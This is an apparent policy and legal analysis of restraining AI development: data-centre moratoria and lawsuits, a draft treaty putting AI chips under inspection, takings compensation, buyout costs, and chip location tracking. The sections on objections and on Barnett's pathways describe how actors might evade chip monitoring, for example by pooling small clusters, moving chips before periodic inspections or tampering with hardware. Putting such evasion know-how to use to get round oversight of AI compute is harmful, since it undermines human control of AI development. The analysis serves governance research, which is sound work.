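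Even a weak legal claim gives a small county reason to be cautious. If its lawyers think a developer has a 1 per cent chance of winning $100 million, the expected loss is $1 million, ten times the fee for which RCM Hill dropped its case. The county would also have to pay its own lawyers, and governments seldom recover their costs when they win. If a government loses a constitutional claim, a federal statute usually makes it pay the other side's lawyers too. A weak claim is more likely to deter a county than Congress, because a national government could absorb a $100 million loss that could exceed a rural county's annual budget.

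Even so, most of the visible evidence shows governments going ahead with moratoria. At least 50 municipalities in North Carolina had adopted them by the time Forsyth County voted. In August, Durham County approved a nine-month moratorium by four votes to one, and the only commissioner who voted against it wanted it to cover smaller data centres as well, according to WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026). By then, developers across the country were bringing federal suits accusing local governments of targeting them, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. These counts can't settle the question, because they leave out moratoria that officials were afraid to propose, which nobody records.

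Lawsuits may do more to change the form of a restriction than to prevent it. Hill County replaced its ban with a checklist, and K&L Gates warns developers that such a process can still delay a project or make it more expensive. The firm also doubts whether the county has the power to require the checklist. In nearby Hood County, however, a judge dismissed a suit by developers seeking automatic approval, which let officials continue their review (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

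Opponents of data centres can also seek restrictions from a state, which has more power than a county. A month after the Chatham ruling, county leaders joined activists in calling for a statewide moratorium (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). In July 2026, New York's governor imposed a one-year statewide pause on discretionary environmental permits for new data centres that would draw more than 50 megawatts. In Ohio, campaigners are collecting signatures for a 2027 state constitutional amendment that would ban new large data centres. Such an amendment would override a right-to-compute statute and any vested right that exists only under state law, though the federal Takings Clause would still apply.

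A state can also discourage construction without banning it, by cutting subsidies. Ohio gave up almost $1.57 billion last year through sales-tax exemptions for data-centre equipment and building materials, nearly 12 times what officials had first expected. A bill that Henry describes would halve the exemption for new projects but leave existing contracts with companies such as Meta, Google and Amazon unchanged.

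All these measures concern unfinished data centres, and existing ones can keep running. The number of protected projects also grows while officials debate a moratorium, because developers have time to establish vested rights. WilmerHale advises developers to obtain key permits early and keep records of what they spend in reliance on them, so that they can claim those rights if a ban comes.

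## Putting privately owned AI chips under public control

Moratoria on data centres do not cover existing AI chips. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would ban large new training runs and have governments bring most of the chips already in use under inspection. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other states would join. Most owners would keep legal title to their chips. Few proposals describe in such detail what governments would do with privately owned AI hardware.

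### What owners would have to do

Article V of the draft applies to any *covered chip cluster*, a set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The *Summary* from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university lab.

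The treaty would bind states, which would then have to pass these duties on to owners:

1. The owner reports the cluster. The government enters its location, chip types and serial numbers in a register and updates this every 90 days.
2. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, the cluster must be in a declared site that international inspectors can visit.
3. The owner accepts continuous monitoring, which may include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use, and checks that repeat some of the chips' declared work.
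4. Nobody may move chips without 14 days' notice and the approval of a new international technical body. A broken chip counts as a working one until that body certifies its destruction.

A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally keep its chips in place and add security equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to send their chips to a larger site, but could keep using them over the internet, much as cloud customers use rented chips. People who own less than the limit could keep their chips at home or at work, provided they did not pool them or use them for prohibited training.

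In Honoré's terms, owners would keep title and the income from permitted work, but would lose much of their control over where the chips are, who may inspect them, and when to sell or scrap them. This is restriction, but it could become removal, because owners would have to switch the chips off if inspectors could not rule out prohibited training. According to MIRI, a state that broke the treaty might also have to give up hardware. Scher and colleagues add that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable if a state keeps violating the treaty. The version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website has "destroy" instead of "disable".

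### Why the limit is 16 chips

The draft sets two limits on training a new model, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and anything smaller would be free. The limit on unmonitored chips follows from how long a given number of chips takes to reach these totals:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip).

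Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | When authorities should have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
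| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

With 16 chips, a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and someone trying to cross the upper one would need two years. A much lower limit would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. The timetable in their appendix reflects this by allowing two years for the smallest clusters. That is more believable than the deadline in Article V, which conflicts with the timetable by giving states 120 days to deal with every cluster above the limit.

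The limit would soon become inadequate if researchers kept finding more efficient training methods. The trend that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured is a roughly threefold improvement in efficiency each year. If it continued, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three to offer the same protection as today. Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement from threefold to sixtyfold. At the highest rate, the limit would have to fall to one chip in about eight months.

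The draft also restricts some AI research, because without these restrictions inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. The exemption for small owners therefore depends on limiting what researchers may study.

### The legal power to take chips

Scher and colleagues write that the United States might carry out Article V through the Takings Clause, by using eminent domain and paying the owners. The clause sets conditions on eminent domain but doesn't grant the power to use it. Congress would have to authorise the taking under one of its own powers, such as those over interstate commerce, defence or carrying out treaties.

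The president could not take control of privately owned AI chips by order alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him any. A treaty would not remove the government's duty to pay the chips' owners, since American courts do not let treaties override constitutional rights.

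Most of the plan would not need eminent domain. A large data centre that kept its chips and admitted inspectors would resemble some existing businesses. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without federal inspectors on site. Moving small clusters is legally riskier because a court might treat it as a seizure if officials controlled the new site.

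### Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

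These figures use a loose definition of ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors may own part of a data centre that the estimates assign to a technology company, and that some companies have pledged their chips as security for loans. If a government bought the chips, investors and lenders could claim part of the payment.

The best-known AI developers rent most of their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented. If the government bought these chips, the cloud companies would receive the money. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose access to the hardware their businesses depend on, and under the *Omnia* steel decision they could probably claim no compensation for their lost contracts.

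The five largest developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers had sold by then. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or ran products such as advertising systems and web search. A government that bought every AI chip to stop the training of powerful models would therefore also interrupt a lot of unrelated business.

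With so few large owners, a government could find most of the chips quickly and negotiate with a handful of legal departments. The remaining 29 per cent would be harder to deal with, because it includes specialist cloud firms, universities and many smaller businesses.

### What a buyout would cost

The draft allows governments to buy chips from owners who would rather sell than move them. It also suggests subsidising electricity for owners who cooperate and paying less for broken chips. Scher and colleagues do not estimate the total cost, but at their price of $500,000 for 16 chips, or $31,250 each, a million H100-equivalents would cost about $31 billion.

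The table also shows the cost at half that price and at one and a half times that price.

| Chips bought | H100-equivalents | At $15,625 each | At $31,250 each | At $46,875 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1 million | $16 billion | $31 billion | $47 billion |
| All outside the five largest owners | 5.8 million | $91 billion | $181 billion | $272 billion |
| All estimated to be running at the end of 2025 | 16 million | $250 billion | $500 billion | $750 billion |
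| All sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | $313 billion | $625 billion | $938 billion |

The lower price is probably more realistic for a large purchase. Chips lose value as better ones come out, and Epoch AI notes that the largest companies pay less per chip than the average customer. A shortage could push prices up, but American courts normally exclude any increase caused by the government's own need for the property. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), for example, the owner of a requisitioned tugboat could not claim the value that the government's wartime demand had added.

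The number of chips is also uncertain and has grown since 2025. OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

Buying all 20 million chips at the middle price would cost about 9 per cent of the American federal government's annual spending, though several states could share the cost, since many of the chips are outside the United States. The draft treaty would cost far less, because the largest data centres would keep their chips. If 5 per cent of the world's chips were in small clusters whose owners all chose to sell, the bill would be about $31 billion.

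Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled all the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. If monitored chips were still in place, it could start a forbidden training run much sooner. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring anyway so that people could keep using existing models.

A buyout would achieve little if sellers could spend the money on new chips. The draft treaty therefore has inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and lets its governing council limit yearly production. A government would also have to exclude from the buyout any chips bought after it announced the programme.

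### Market value and lost business

The sums above cover only the chips. When the American government takes property, it normally pays the owner its market value and nothing for lost business. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the army took farmland in Maryland from a family that grew and canned a special grade of corn there. The family could not find similar land elsewhere and lost the business, but the Supreme Court allowed payment only for the land.

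Suppose a company has 10,000 chips worth $312.5 million and uses them to run a chatbot. The company is worth $1 billion with the chips and $200 million without them, because it cannot get replacements. If the government takes the chips and pays their market price, the company loses $800 million and receives $312.5 million, or 39 per cent of its loss. The market price already includes the rent an ordinary buyer could earn from the chips, so the remaining $487.5 million is value lost from things like customers and staff, which are worth less to the company without the hardware.

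Owners may be entitled to more compensation if the government takes over a running business. During the Second World War, the army occupied a commercial laundry in Omaha for several years. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could also claim for the lost value of its customer routes. A government that temporarily ran a private data centre might similarly owe compensation for the business's lost value, but probably not if it bought the chips and moved them elsewhere.

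This rule keeps a buyout affordable but gives owners a strong reason to prevent one. The company in the example would gain by spending up to $487.5 million on lobbying if that were certain to stop the purchase.

### Barnett's pathways to losing control

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could deprive governments of the option of restraining AI, and property law is not among them. Seven concern the technology, such as better training methods and the release of dangerous models, and the other eight concern hardware and politics. The first two columns of the table follow Barnett, and the third adds the role of private ownership.

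| Development | Could governments reverse it? | Part that private ownership plays |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cannot trace existing chips | With difficulty | Resale and smuggling leave chips with owners nobody has recorded |
| Governments cannot trace newly made chips | With difficulty | More chip factories would mean more owners to supervise |
| Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Yes | Whoever holds the chips has the best opportunity to tamper |
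| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty | Users resist a ban even if they own nothing |
| AI companies gain influence | Yes | Owners can lobby for protection that courts would not give them |
| States refuse international inspection | Yes | Small; secret military sites matter more |
| States will not punish violations | Yes | Small |
| Relations between the great powers worsen | With difficulty | Small |

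The absence of property law from this list is only weak evidence that it does not matter. Barnett was looking for changes that would make restraint harder in future, and constitutional protection for owners is old and fairly stable. He also did not set out to study compensation. But his list suggests that ownership could harm a restraint policy most through the number of places where chips end up and the political strength of the companies that own them.

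Barnett argues that when chips are widely dispersed, the number left untraced matters more than their share of the total. If governments traced 99 per cent of 20 million chips, 200,000 would still be missing. The danger would then depend, as after a buyback, on how many of them a single owner held. He thinks wide distribution may be practically irreversible, but new production is easier to track because so few factories make advanced chips. Some of the missing chips might belong to governments, which could stockpile them before a ban or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors.

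As companies, armies and households come to rely on AI, they would all lose more if it were restricted, and they see those losses more clearly than the risks they would avoid. Investors who have paid for data centres in the expectation of better models would also lose money. Barnett would address this by letting people keep using existing AI systems, which would protect much of the value that users get from them, but not the profits that investors expect from future models.

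Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against milder regulation. Their leaders usually believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain a great deal from building it. The companies might also use AI to persuade the public. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-written news site that attacked its critics. He thinks the companies' influence is reversible, which seems optimistic if their wealth grows along with society's dependence on their products.

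### Renting chips instead of selling them

Barnett recommends that states limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies. This would keep the hardware in a few big data centres and still give small businesses access to it.

The policy would also change who has legal rights. The government would normally have to pay a start-up for taking 100 chips the start-up owned, but probably not for taking away its contract to rent them. Limiting future sales would cost the government little now, since chip makers have no general right to compensation for the potential customers they lose.

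Renting chips makes them easier to control only if the cloud company knows who its customers are. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese firms avoid American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A pending bill would let the US Commerce Department regulate this remote access.

The recommendation would also send more business to the large companies that already own most of the chips, strengthening the political influence that Barnett worries about. A government could reduce this problem by encouraging publicly owned or university-run computing centres, which would keep chips in a few known places without adding to the largest companies' share.

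### Tracking chips where they are

If a government could check remotely where a chip was and what it was doing, it would have less reason to move the chip or buy it. One way to check location is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a signal. Data in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer for it.

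Nvidia uses a similar method. On 30 November 2026, it began requiring specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software infers a chip's location from server data and signal delays. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A cloud company that accepts tracking as a condition of buying chips would have little basis for claiming later that the tracking took its property.

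Congress is considering a broader requirement, the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory system for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed in early December 2026. In March the semiconductor industry's trade association called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

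The act would do much less than Article V. It covers exported chips but not those inside the United States, where the largest owners are based. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

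Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal what it is computing. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, because training a large model needs much faster links between chips than running one does. They rely on another research group's estimates that good methods for secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop. They hope engineers could then refit existing chips within one or two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. Software updates could add some tracking sooner, but owners could refuse to install them. Until secure methods exist, they want inspectors to have physical access to the chips.

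### Objections to the plan

A determined state could hide chips from foreign inspectors, and private groups could try to train a model across many small clusters. If slow internet links did not hold them back, 1,000 people contributing 16 chips each could reach the draft's upper limit in less than a day. The draft would count their linked chips as one illegal cluster, but someone would have to detect it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted number of chips, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he admits that skilled groups might evade the providers. Scher and colleagues reply that governments can quickly find the large sites that hold most of the chips, and that whistleblowers, sales records and electricity use would help find the rest. Their answer is convincing for commercial data centres but weaker for a secret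 military project, because the state responsible for reporting the chips would be hiding them.

The monitoring would also give officials access to much private information. A developer that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to submit its code and data in advance. An American company would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector before using its own chips for the training. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices and allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues cite existing inspections of nuclear plants and limits on publishing nuclear research. These precedents support inspecting buildings better than they support the draft's plan to interview and track AI researchers, who may number in the tens of thousands.

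Others may fear the power the treaty would give those who run it. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its governing council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft also allows for mechanisms that would let the council switch chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison will persuade readers who think superintelligence is likely soon, but those who doubt it would think the treaty gives two governments new powers for little benefit.

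The plan could also make small owners dependent on their larger competitors. A university with 100 chips might have to move them into a building run by Google or Microsoft, which would control the electricity, the network connection and physical access. The university would still own the chips, but its ownership would be worth little unless the site were publicly run or a contract guaranteed access at a fair price.
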